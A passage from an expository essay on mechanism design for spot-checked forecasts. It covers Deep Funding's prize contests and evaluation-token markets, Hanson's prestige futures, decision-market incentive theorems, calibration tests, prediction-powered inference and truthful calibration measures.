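The organisers have fixed some of the problems. The Huber loss reduces the effect of extreme answers. Contestants can publish their write-ups after submissions close, so they needn't show rivals their methods, though some posted earlier. The write-ups reveal much of the gaming. According to Anas's write-up for the top-level contest, the organisers add some new jury answers to the public score and save others for the final ranking. This limits the gain from fitting the public score if the saved answers cover enough projects.

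The status report also proposes that contestants submit programs instead of files of weights, so that the organisers can reuse the programs in later rounds. A further benefit, which the organisers don't claim, is that they could run the programs on projects chosen after the deadline, so nobody could fit the answers link by link. A program could still copy the pre-filled weights, so the jurors on those projects would have to work without pre-filled weights.

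Any such check still needs jurors. Niemerg recommends funding a project only if someone connected with it completes the evaluation. That would give the organisers up to 98 informed jurors and let them draw the projects for the final ranking at random from the full list, instead of relying on the maintainers who happened to agree to a call.

Niemerg's plan would also give jurors a stake in their own verdicts. A maintainer who compares rival projects gains if they do badly, and one who overstates her own project's originality keeps more of its money. The plan would need a rule against jurors judging questions that affect their own project's payment. The rule would be easy to apply to originality questions but much harder to apply to the top-level shares, because all 98 projects compete for the same $350,000.

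## Markets in which a bet counts only if the item is checked

Entrants in Deep Funding's prize contests have to submit weights for thousands of links, even if they know only a few projects well. A market lets people bet on just the items they know about. Since the judges can't examine everything, bets on items that never get a verdict usually don't count.

### Betting on what historians will think

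The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a market for science in *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018). Prestige brings scientists jobs and grants, but today's judgments of it are crude, and groups of researchers can inflate one another's reputations. Hanson thought historians could judge much better by looking back after about 30 years. They couldn't study every paper, so they would study a random sample.

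Each paper would have an asset that people could trade from the start. If the paper is picked in the draw, several independent groups of historians would rank it against other papers of its time, and the median ranking would determine what the asset pays. The historians would consider how important the topic was, how good the arguments were, and how influential the paper could have been if more people had noticed it. If the paper isn't picked, the asset would pay nothing.

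Hanson pointed out that people already trade 30-year bonds and can sell them early, so they might also trade bets that take 30 years to settle. But a trader who sells after three years earns money by predicting what buyers will think then, so she has reason to predict the historians' judgment only if the buyers care about it. The stakes would also have to earn a return in the meantime, because few people would lock up cash for 30 years to correct a small error in a price. In a later post, *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, Hanson cites an average return on US shares of 7% a year after inflation, at which $1 grows to $7.60 in 30 years.

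The later post proposes paying for the judging with the same growth, which turns $1 into $1 million in 204 years. It also suggests evaluating perhaps 1% of researchers and sampling related ones together to save work.

The historians would face spot-checks too. Hanson wanted perhaps a one-in-three chance that historians 30 years later would re-evaluate their verdicts, with much of their money and status depending on the result. Each generation would then predict the next one's verdicts, so a bias that every generation shared would go uncorrected. As a first step, he suggested hiring several teams of historians to rank random work from 30 to 300 years ago. If the teams disagreed badly, there would be little for a market to predict.

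### Tokens that pay only if the jury evaluates a project

The Deep Funding market applies a similar idea to software, with a wait of months instead of decades. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, describe separate markets for each project's share of the money, its originality and the weights of its dependencies. The tokens for shares of the money all pay out, because the jury's comparisons produce a share for every project. The tokens for originality and dependencies pay out only if the jury evaluates that project.

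The originality market works as follows, if the jury evaluates ten of the 98 projects.

1. A trader exchanges $1 for a set of 98 evaluation tokens, one per project. The ten tokens for the evaluated projects will each pay 10 cents and the other 88 nothing, so the whole set is always worth $1.
2. She can split any evaluation token into an UP token and a DOWN token for that project. If the jury puts the project's originality at 80%, UP gets 8 of the 10 cents and DOWN gets 2.
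3. She keeps whichever she thinks is too cheap and sells the other.

With a random draw, each evaluation token is worth 10/98 × 10 cents, or 1.02 cents. If traders expect an originality of 80%, UP sells for 0.82 cents. This price depends on both the chance of an evaluation and the expected verdict, but the relative price isolates the verdict:

price of UP / price of evaluation token = (q × expected verdict / s) / (q / s) = expected verdict

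Here q is the chance that the jury evaluates the project, and s is the number of projects it evaluates. The market prices UP and DOWN in evaluation tokens, so traders can bet on the verdict without estimating q.

Paying 1/s per evaluated project, where s is the probability that a project is evaluated, is a form of inverse-probability weighting. If the jury evaluates five projects instead of ten, each project is half as likely to be evaluated but pays twice as much if it is.

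The stakes on any one project are small, though. Suppose a trader puts $1,000 into sets of tokens, then reads a project's code and concludes that its originality is 80%, while the market price implies 70%. If she uses all her evaluation tokens for that project to buy UP tokens at the market price, she expects to gain about $1.46. She would need the same advantage on all 98 projects to expect $143. The market suits programs that can assess every project cheaply, and Yeung and colleagues expect most traders to be AIs.

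### Why the draw has to be random and secret

The relative price predicts the verdict *if the jury evaluates the project*. Yeung and colleagues point out that when projects are drawn at random, this is the same as predicting the verdict the jury would give to any project, whether or not it is drawn. They add that traders mustn't know in advance which projects the jury will evaluate, and compare them to students who have to study every topic because any of them could come up in the exam.

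Without a random draw, prices can be badly wrong even if every trader is honest. Suppose half of a group of projects are original work, with a true originality of 80%, and half are modified copies, with an originality of 20%. Traders can't tell which are which. The average is 50%, which would be the price with a random draw. Now suppose complaints lead the jury to evaluate half of the copies but only one in twenty of the originals. The evaluated projects average 25%, so traders will set the price there. The projects that the jury didn't evaluate average 59%, but they would keep only 25% of their money.

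The actual draw for dependencies depended largely on which maintainers agreed to talk to the organisers, so it was not random. It was also not secret, because the answers released during the prize contest revealed three of the projects the jury had evaluated. If the dependency tokens were still trading, anyone could see which ones were likely to pay and how much.

Yeung and colleagues also hope that the market will correct for bias in the jury. The argument is that traders who don't know who the jurors are can't predict their biases and will bet on the true value instead. This works for one juror's personal preferences, but not for preferences that most Ethereum developers share, which traders can predict without knowing any names. Some contestants suspected one such preference, a reluctance to fund large companies.

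### What the trial found

The trial in late 2025 ran a market alongside the prize contest. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, traders staked over $10,000 on how the jury would divide the credit among 45 projects. The organisers had subsidised ten model builders so they could take part. Five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers don't give results for the other two.

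The market also used about $44,000 of liquidity, money set aside so that traders always have someone to trade with, and about $38,000 came back at the end. Apart from any fees, the other $6,000 went to the traders, so as a group they made money. Some profits were therefore to be expected, although the organisers call the five profits good news.

The organisers treat the $6,000 as the cost of information, assuming that the final prices were closer to the jury's scores than the opening prices were. They have both sets of prices and the scores, so they could test this. The result would be worth publishing, because the scheme is short of jurors and the $6,000 could instead have paid each of the trial's 45 jurors $133.

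The trial market covered only top-level shares, so all its tokens paid out. It tested whether people will bet on a jury's opinion, but not whether they will bet carefully on items that the jury may never look at.

For the $350,000 round that followed, the organisers offered trading credits to people who did well in the market. These traders could keep any profit but had to return only what was left if they lost money. Like the forgiven fines in the first section, this arrangement rewards reckless bets by people who know nothing. Yeung and colleagues argue that a market removes the incentive to enter several times, since splitting a stake among accounts doesn't increase the winnings. Credits restore that incentive if one person can collect them under several names.

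The organisers found that prices barely move if a market has too much liquidity and swing wildly if it has too little. When they published their status report, traders had made only $1,500 of trades in markets that would divide $350,000. With so little trading, the payments would mostly follow the opening prices, which came from the trial's winning model and the AI's dependency weights.

### When the forecast decides whether there is a check

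Yeung and colleagues rely on a random draw to justify the prices, but also want volatile prices to trigger a jury verdict. Anyone who thinks a weight is wrong could also pay for a verdict. They expect this to be rare, because the threat alone should discourage manipulation. Gooen had similarly suggested that Samantha could read the predictions and challenge the most doubtful ones. He thought this might be more efficient than a random draw, but saw that predictors might adapt to what they expected her to choose.

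The appeal is obvious, since a jury's time seems wasted on prices that nobody disputes. But the incentives can go badly wrong. Suppose Samantha wants to catch exaggerated praise. She checks half of the papers to which a predictor gives at least a 60% chance of a high score, and only one in twenty of the rest. A predictor who believes 40% has an expected quadratic score of 0.76 if she says so and 0.72 if she says 60%. Her expected pay, in units of the full payment for a check, is

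honest report of 40%: 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.038

report of 60%: 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36

She earns more than nine times as much by exaggerating, under a rule that was meant to catch exaggeration.

Inverse-probability weighting fixes this, because the predictor then expects 0.76 for honesty and 0.72 for saying 60%. But it multiplies payments by 20 for the rare checks and by 2 for the common ones. Samantha's organiser, who paid $400 when the chance of a check was 10%, would pay $800 at 5% and $80 at 50%.

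The organiser's bill also becomes less predictable. If a predictor puts all hundred papers below 60% and Samantha draws lots for each one separately, she will check five on average, at up to $800 each. About one month in eight, she will check eight or more.

In the Deep Funding market, someone could also profit from triggering a check. An evaluation token costs about 1 cent if projects are drawn at random, and pays about 10 cents if the jury evaluates the project, whatever the jury decides. Someone who held thousands of these tokens for one project could trade wildly in its UP and DOWN tokens until the jury evaluated it. The design makes this harder by providing no liquidity for exchanging single evaluation tokens for cash, so the trader would first have to find someone willing to sell them.

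### The decision-market theorem

The same problem arises whenever forecasts help decide which forecasts can be scored. The best-known case is the *decision market*, which Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast what would happen under each option, the decision maker chooses the option with the best forecast, and bets on the others don't count. Choosing an option corresponds to checking an item.

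In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who can hire developer A or developer B. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the figure for B but believes A's should be 70%. If she corrects only A's figure, the manager still hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and she earns money for her correction.

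Suppose the expert's reward is the improvement in the quadratic score over the previous forecast. The table compares an honest report with one that puts B at 65%. She raises A to 70% in both reports.

| How the manager decides and pays | Honest report | Report with B at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the favourite | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Hires the favourite 95% of the time, with unweighted scores | 0.0005 | 0.0084 |
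| Hires the favourite 95% of the time, and divides each score by the chance of that choice | 0.0100 | −0.0125 |

Randomness alone doesn't make the expert honest. With unweighted scores, she still does better by lying, because her prediction about B will probably never be scored. Weighting the scores makes the lie unprofitable by increasing her penalty in the unlikely event that the manager hires B anyway.

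Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove the general result. They require that an expert maximise her expected pay for a forecast only by reporting what she believes, and that nobody be able to gain by changing the decision. A payment formula with these properties exists only if every option has a positive chance, whatever the forecasts are. The formula must also take those chances into account. The simplest one is

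payment = score of the forecast for the chosen option / probability of choosing that option

Every option needs some chance of being chosen. Suppose that after some final forecast the manager never hires B, and consider two experts who agree about A but disagree about B. Any given report earns both experts the same on average, because B's results never appear, so the same report must be best for both. That report can't be honest for both experts, because their beliefs differ.

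The other half of the proof shows that the probability of choosing an option cancels out of an expert's expected pay. Her expected pay for option *a* is the probability that the manager chooses *a*, times her expected score on *a*, divided by the same probability. This equals her expected score, as if each option had a separate market and every market paid out, so she no longer has any financial reason to care what the manager chooses.

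Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions she is unlikely to grade, unless every question has some chance of being graded and the less likely ones count for more.

The theorem implies that a manager must sometimes hire the developer she thinks is worse, and the 2011 paper acknowledges that this isn't credible behaviour. This is a much smaller problem for an organiser of spot-checks, who only risks having a juror spend an afternoon on an uninteresting project.

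The organiser's main constraint is money, because the largest possible payment grows without limit as an option's probability of being checked approaches zero. In Samantha's case, each score is worth up to $40 before weighting, so an organiser who can afford at most $8,000 for one check must give every paper at least a 0.5% chance of being checked.

The theorem still lets her look at the final forecasts before choosing the probabilities. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know the rule as long as they trust that every option has a chance of being chosen. Deep Funding could therefore keep its volatility trigger in a modified form. The organisers would give volatile projects a high chance of an evaluation and stable ones a low chance, draw lots, and weight the payouts to match. But traders would then buy tokens without knowing how much a correct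 bet pays, and the 2011 paper lists such variable payouts as an obstacle to real decision markets.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes mechanisms based on proxy forecasts, so that the decision maker doesn't have to take options that look inferior. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, randomness is unnecessary if people report at the same time without seeing one another's reports, because each person's uncertainty about the others serves the same purpose. This might help Samantha if her predictors submitted their forecasts in secret, but in a market everyone can see the price.

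The theorem covers only what a trader earns from her current forecast, so it doesn't rule out misleading other traders now to profit later by correcting their mistakes. It also assumes that traders care only about what the market pays them, which is clearly false of people whose own projects are up for funding.

### Does manipulation only pay other traders?

The Deep Funding organisers argue that if a project buys its own tokens to raise its share, other traders can sell at the inflated price and collect the difference when the jury reports. Gitcoin makes the same argument about projects that bribe their communities for support. The Deep Funding organisers also claim that attempts to game the market make it more resilient, because they increase the profits of honest traders.

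The argument is sound if the manipulator wants only to make money from the bet. But the price also determines how much funding a project receives. Suppose a project deserves 1% of the $350,000, or $3,500. If its owner pushes the price to 3%, the project gets $10,500. She will accept any loss on the bet smaller than the extra $7,000.

The loss could be far smaller than that. The trial used a different pricing formula, but the logarithmic rule from the Foretold trial allows a rough estimate. In a market on 98 projects that all start at the same price, with a maximum subsidy of $44,000, moving one project from 1% to 3% costs about $196. The owner gets $107 back when the jury confirms the 1%, so she loses $89 on the bet and gains $7,000.

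Other traders would have to push the price back, and they would earn little for doing so. To bet against one project, a trader buys full sets of tokens, sells that project's tokens and keeps the rest. Returning the price to 1% would tie up about $10,500 until the jury reported, for a profit equal to the owner's loss of $89, a return of less than 1%. The trader also takes the risk that the jury likes the project, and the owner could raise the price again the next day.

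Counter-trading looks better in the originality market. In the organisers' example, a project with a true originality of 80% buys UP tokens until the market says 100%. Someone who buys DOWN at 5% of an evaluation token gets 20% back, which is four times the stake. But the bet counts only if the jury evaluates the project, and the project keeps the extra money only if the jury doesn't (assuming a verdict replaces the price). Manipulation therefore pays whenever

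(1 − q) × extra funding > q × loss on the bet if the jury evaluates the project

Go-ethereum, with a 10% share of the pool, would receive $7,000 in extra funding. If the jury evaluates one project in ten, the loss would have to exceed $63,000 to deter it.

Hanson's market for scientific papers would have the same weakness, and success would make it worse, because he wanted jobs and grants to follow the prices. He even invited institutions to trade when the prices disagreed with their own choices. A scientist whose next job depended on a price could afford to risk large losses to move it, since the bets would probably never count.

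The organisers have other defences. Gitcoin's rules allow an evaluator's or the operators' judgment to override the market if manipulation is suspected, such as when a model gives zero to every project except one. However, a rise from 1% to 3% is much harder to spot. Paid evaluations would mainly help projects that think the market undervalues them. An overvalued project has no reason to request one, and everyone else loses only a little from its gain, so they have little reason to request one either.

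More frequent overrides wouldn't be enough on their own. With $7,000 to gain and $89 to lose, the owner would be deterred only if the jury corrected the price nearly 99% of the time. It would work better to make her post a deposit of about $7,000 and forfeit it whenever a verdict was far below the market price. An even chance of a verdict would then make the manipulation unprofitable. Yeung and colleagues already propose that anyone who adds a project to the list should post a deposit and lose it if the project doesn't rank in the top 128. Extending this to inflated prices would be a small change, although owners of honest projects could then lose money if the jury was harsh.

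## Calibration tests, and how a forecaster who knows nothing can pass them

People trust an unchecked forecast, whether a market price or a predictor's report, because of how similar forecasts turned out. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the items given a 70% probability turn out to be true. Checking a random sample measures calibration only roughly, and passing the test is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

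### What fifty checks can show

Suppose a predictor gives 70% to several hundred papers, Samantha reviews 50 of them at random, and 35 get high scores. The observed frequency is exactly 70%, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The true rate among all the papers given 70% could therefore be anywhere from about 57% to 83%.

A test this coarse passes many bad forecasts. If only 60% of these papers deserved high scores, the observed frequency would still fall between 57% and 83% about two-thirds of the time. As with the hit rates in Replication Markets, estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points would take more than 300 checks.

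Most predictors use several probabilities, so each probability gets fewer checks. Suppose the 50 checked forecasts are split evenly among 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor will then have an average gap of about 10 percentage points between her forecasts and the observed frequencies. This average gap, weighted by how often she used each forecast, is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), a standard measure of miscalibration.

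### Correcting forecasts that are too high or too low

An organiser who finds a large gap between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen can correct for it, which is called *recalibration*. In *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra quote figures from Philip Tetlock's study of pundits' predictions between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. A reader who knew this could replace each optimist's 65% with 15%.

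The correction applies to unchecked items only if the checked ones are a random sample of those given the same forecast. In Replication Markets, which claims were tested depended on feasibility, so the correction would hold only for claims that somebody could replicate.

Small corrections can also do more harm than good. An observed frequency based on 50 checks is typically off by 6.5 points, so replacing a 70% forecast with it helps, on average, only if the forecast was off by more than that. Recalibration can't add knowledge, because it moves every item with the same forecast by the same amount.

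*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested two corrections on language models. Before answering each question, eleven models from 2024 and 2025 predicted whether a judge, the language model Llama 3.3 70B, would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The five sets of questions covered medical diagnosis, factual trivia, competition mathematics, university-level exams and scientific programming. Smaller models typically predicted their grades no better than random guessing would, and some were overconfident while others were underconfident.

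The researchers then gave each model a "report card" with its most common past grade on each set of questions. They also trained four small models further on their own past grades. The table shows the average change in those four models' share of correct predictions across the five sets, in percentage points.

| Model | With a report card | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 | −2 |
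| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 | +52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | +7 |

The abstract's "up to 55%" is the best result of any model. Across all eleven models, the report card added about 13 points on average.

Even the large gains may show little self-knowledge, because a model could achieve them by always repeating the most common grade on its report card, as the idle predictor did with the base rate. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B gained 91 points, so its predictions must have gone from at most 9% correct to at least 91%. It could have done this by predicting "bad" every time. Ashley and colleagues note that predictions after training were much stronger for the smaller models, whose grades were more concentrated. The before and after figures also come from different questions, and the mathematics set has only 30 problems, of which the researchers kept about a quarter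 for testing. Comparing the models' predictions with a constant guess of the most common grade would show whether the models can tell their good answers from their bad ones.

### Estimating the average verdict

Even badly calibrated forecasts can help estimate what share of all the papers deserve high scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this, which uses the verdicts to measure how far off the predictions are. In its simplest form,

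estimate = average prediction on unchecked items + average of (verdict − prediction) on checked items

Suppose a list has 1,000 papers, and the crowd gives each either 70% or 20%. Samantha reviews 100 at random.

| Crowd's forecast | Papers reviewed | High scores among them | Papers not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 | 24 | 360 |
| 20% | 58 | 6 | 540 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 900 |

On the 900 unreviewed papers, the crowd's average forecast is 40%. On the reviewed ones it is 41%, but only 30% got high scores, so the crowd was 11 points too high. The corrected estimate is 40 − 11 = 29%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 37%. Samantha's verdicts alone would give 30%, with an interval from 21% to 39%. She would have to review about 128 papers instead of 100 to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one without the crowd.

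The method doesn't require the predictors to be honest or hard-working. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased even when the predictor is biased. If the predictors exaggerate on every paper, they also exaggerate on the reviewed ones, so the correction removes the exaggeration. This works as long as the reviewed papers are drawn at random after the predictors submit their forecasts.

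Useless predictions can still widen the interval by adding noise. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the predictions by a factor λ chosen from the data. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the verdicts. They find that this method is essentially never worse than using the verdicts alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of verdicts an organiser needs. With a very long list and a crowd like the one above, Samantha would need about 240 reviews to estimate the average to within 5 points, or about 320 without the crowd.

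The predictions must not come from a model trained on the same verdicts used to correct it. Such a model would seem to need hardly any correction, like the Deep Funding models fitted to the released answers. The organiser could train the model on some of the verdicts and correct it with the rest, but this wastes data. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) rotate which verdicts are used for training and which for correction, so that every verdict is used for both. This gives narrower intervals than a single split.

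Samantha could also review a larger share of the papers whose predictions are least certain. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) shows how to get valid confidence intervals from checks chosen this way, and the intervals can be narrower for the same number of verdicts. As with payments, inverse-probability weighting corrects for the papers' unequal chances of being reviewed.

If only the average is needed, paying predictors may be poor value. When predictions are calibrated, their errors have a lower variance than the verdicts by exactly Δ, the gain in expected quadratic score from reading. The careful predictor from the first section reduced the variance from 0.20 to 0.15, so ten of Samantha's reviews would estimate the average about as precisely as thirteen without predictions. The predictor's expected pay was $3,400, so hiring the predictor for this alone makes sense only if each of Samantha's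 reviews costs well over $1,000.

### Calibrated against any weather

Most organisers want to know whose forecasts to trust on individual items, and calibration is a poor guide to that. In Foster and Vohra's example, the weather alternates between dry and rainy days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Calibrated in the long run? | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | | |
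| Forecaster A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | yes | 0.75 |
| Forecaster B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | yes | 1.00 |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | no | 0.99 |

Forecaster A passes the calibration test without noticing the pattern, while C fails it despite being almost as useful as B.

Forecaster A needed to know that it rains half the time. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster doesn't need to know even that. If she sees each day's weather before making the next forecast, and can choose her forecasts partly at random, she can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. This holds even if an opponent who knows her method and all her past forecasts chooses the weather to make her fail. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the result without review because it "cannot be true".

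Hart's own proof, from 1995, treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker".

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. Each day she could work out the probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. When she said 70%, the true probability would be between 65% and 75%. Over many such days luck would add perhaps 5 points of error, so it would rain on 60% to 80% of them. Her forecasts would be off by at most 10 points.
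2. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might choose.
3. With a fixed number of days and a fixed list of possible forecasts, the game is finite. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies. If a player of such a game has a good reply to every strategy of her opponent, she also has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of them.

That single strategy requires no knowledge of the weather. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to keep the expected gap at or below 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for a gap of 10 percentage points and 8,000 for a gap of 5. The forecaster uses N different forecasts, and each needs about N² days for luck to average out. Later work has found that fewer days are enough in the very long run, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) is about how many fewer.

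The minimax theorem shows that the strategy exists but not what it is. Other proofs construct one from the forecaster's record. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days she said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days she said 50%. Today she picks one of these two forecasts at random. If it rains, forecasting 40% would make her record worse and forecasting 50% would improve it. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains, so her record hardly worsens.

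The randomness is essential. If the rainmaker could predict her exact forecast, he could make it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and she would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points every day. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes Oakes' original argument that no forecasting method without randomness is calibrated for every sequence. It also cites a method by Kakade and Foster that needs only enough randomness to round each forecast up or down by a small amount.

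### Stricter tests, and the ones that work

The organiser could make the test stricter by looking separately at even-numbered days, days after rain, or days that follow two dry ones. This would expose someone who says 50% every day when two dry days always follow two wet ones. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass all such checks at once, even if they include every rule that a computer could apply.

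*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result from calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and, at least 95% of the time, passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows only the test can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever the weather. The proof follows Hart's steps. If she knew how nature chose the weather, she could pass by reporting the true probabilities, so by the minimax theorem she has a single strategy that passes at least 95% of the time however nature chooses. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a secret test amounts to a random choice among known ones.

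Shmaya proved in 2008 that unlimited time doesn't help a test catch ignorant forecasters either, if the test uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes seen. The proof covers every such test that satisfies a mild technical condition.

A tester can ask for the forecaster's whole theory, including what she would have forecast if events had gone differently. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that is unlikely to reject a true theory and that nobody can pass by choosing theories at random. Foster and Vohra caution that such tests can take an extremely long time to expose a forecaster who knows nothing.

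Fortnow and Vohra (2009) exploit the limits of computers instead. Their test reads the outcomes as a large number followed by its possible factors, and fails anyone who didn't give high probability to a correct factorisation when one appears. An ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers quickly, which no known method can do on an ordinary computer. This shows that hard tests exist, but forecasts about papers or weather don't involve factoring.

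Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues assume that nature follows a process people can learn from data. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make sharp long-run predictions, which an ignorant forecaster can't do reliably. But if the assumption is wrong, the test may fail someone with a correct theory.

The most useful option for an organiser with many predictors is to compare them. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. Suppose it rains on half of all days, Carl always says 50%, and Ruth knows the true probabilities. On the days when Ruth says 90%, it rains about 90% of the time, so Carl's 50% is clearly too low.

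This works only if one of the forecasters knows the truth, and it needs many checks. If two predictors each use five different probabilities, there are 25 possible combinations, so 50 checks would give an average of only two per combination.

These theorems don't rule out paying by a proper scoring rule. In the table above, A is perfectly calibrated, but her quadratic score is far below B's. Foster and Vohra point out that a score can't certify a single forecaster, because nobody knows how well a perfect one would have done on the same events. Scores can still show which of two forecasters did better, which is usually all an organiser needs to know to divide money among predictors.

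### When every forecast comes before the first check

The ignorant forecaster needs feedback because she chooses each forecast by looking at how the earlier ones turned out. In Samantha's scheme, the predictors submit all hundred forecasts before Samantha reviews anything, so they can't correct their record along the way.

The proof also fails at its first step. Suppose Samantha has lenient months, when 60% of papers get high scores, and harsh months, when only 10% do. The two are equally likely, and nobody knows in advance which is coming. A predictor who has to submit all her predictions before seeing any verdicts can't be calibrated in both kinds of month, even if she knows these odds exactly, whereas one who saw the verdicts one at a time would soon notice and adjust.

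That protection can also make an honest expert fail. The honest forecast for an average paper is 35%, which will look badly wrong in either kind of month. When a common cause affects many verdicts, an organiser needs several rounds before she can fairly call anyone miscalibrated.

Submitting forecasts in one batch doesn't stop an idle predictor who already knows the base rate, because she needs no feedback. If the rounds are monthly, she can also use the published verdicts from one round to adjust her forecasts in the next, though only a dozen times a year.

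### Measuring calibration without punishing honesty

An organiser may still want to measure calibration, if only to decide whether forecasts need correcting. If predictors know she will rank or pay them by the result, most measures give them a reason to lie.

This happens even when all the forecasts come first. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that under every calibration measure known before theirs, a predictor never does worse by replacing all her forecasts with their average. In their example, the true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster uses each probability only once, so the observed frequency for each forecast is either 0% or 100%, and her ECE is at least 33 points however many checks there are. Someone who says 50% every time has an error close to zero.

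Their alternative, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), picks a dividing line d at random between 0 and 1 and sorts the m checked forecasts into those below d and those at or above it. With r for a forecast and x for the outcome (1 or 0),

ATB = average over d of [(sum of r − x below d)² + (sum of r − x at or above d)²] / m²

It is fair to honest forecasters because the variances of independent outcomes add up. Luck contributes the same expected amount to ATB however the forecasts are grouped, so a predictor can't reduce that amount by using fewer different forecasts. The only other contribution comes from differences between the reported and true probabilities, which are zero for an honest forecaster.

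Below are the results on each measure, over ten checks, for the two predictors from the first section. One reads the papers and predicts either 50% or 5%, and the other always predicts 27.5%.

| Expected result | Careful and honest | Idle | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.11 | idle |
| ATB (lower is better) | 0.015 | 0.020 | careful |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.80 | careful |

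ATB is still a poor basis for pay. Both predictors are calibrated, so both results approach zero as the number of checks grows, and the careful predictor's advantage shrinks too. The argument also assumes independent outcomes, an assumption that Samantha's lenient and harsh months would violate.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, predictors have more room to cheat. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of this problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, with an example in which events come in groups of three. The first is a coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 groups, the coin has typically landed heads 46 or 54 times rather than exactly 50, so her ECE is above zero.

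A dishonest forecaster can cancel out this luck. If the coin lands heads, she says 50% for the second event, which she knows won't happen. If it lands tails, she says 50% for the third, which she knows will happen. Exactly half of her 50% forecasts then come true, and her ECE is zero. But in every group she has hidden an outcome she knew for certain, and her average quadratic score falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

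Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the incentive by scoring only a random half of the forecasts and averaging the score over all possible draws. The forecaster doesn't know which errors will count, so she can't reliably cancel them. In the coin example, the trick no longer helps her, because a coin toss may count when the forecast meant to offset it doesn't. If only a tenth of the forecasts counted, the trick would increase her typical error by about a third. Under their measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is always at most a fixed multiple of the lowest anyone could achieve.

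Spot-checks offer similar protection if Samantha withholds her verdicts until all the forecasts have been submitted. If she publishes each verdict as she reaches it, predictors know exactly which errors count and can keep offsetting them.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) studies measures based on how well people would do if they acted on the forecasts. These measures also reward forecasters for offsetting earlier errors. Other problems remain even when only a random subset of forecasts counts. For example, a tiny change in a forecast can cause a large change in the measured error.

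*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive in sequence, no measure that distinguishes calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can always make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster predicts heads or tails for ten coin tosses, then predicts ten events that are certain to happen. About one time in a thousand, all ten coins land tails. If she is honest, her record shows ten 50% forecasts of heads, none of which occurred, and ten correct forecasts of 100%. If she instead keeps saying 50% after the tosses, half of the twenty outcomes she forecast occur and her record looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that favours records that look calibrated will therefore reward her for lying in this rare case.

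Because such cases are so rare, the gain from lying can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues build a measure that comes close to this limit. It subtracts an allowance for luck from an ordinary calibration error, then adds a small amount of squared error, which a forecaster can minimise only by being honest. As the number of forecasts grows, the largest fraction by which lying can reduce the expected error shrinks almost exponentially.

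## Moderation by prediction, and participants who want a wrong answer

Most predictors in the earlier schemes wanted money or a prize and didn't care what the verdict was, but people on online forums often do. A seller wants his advertisement to stay up, and a user in a quarrel wants her opponent's comment taken down. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* warns that some people report content they merely dislike so that the platform will censor it. User reports therefore need more robust review.

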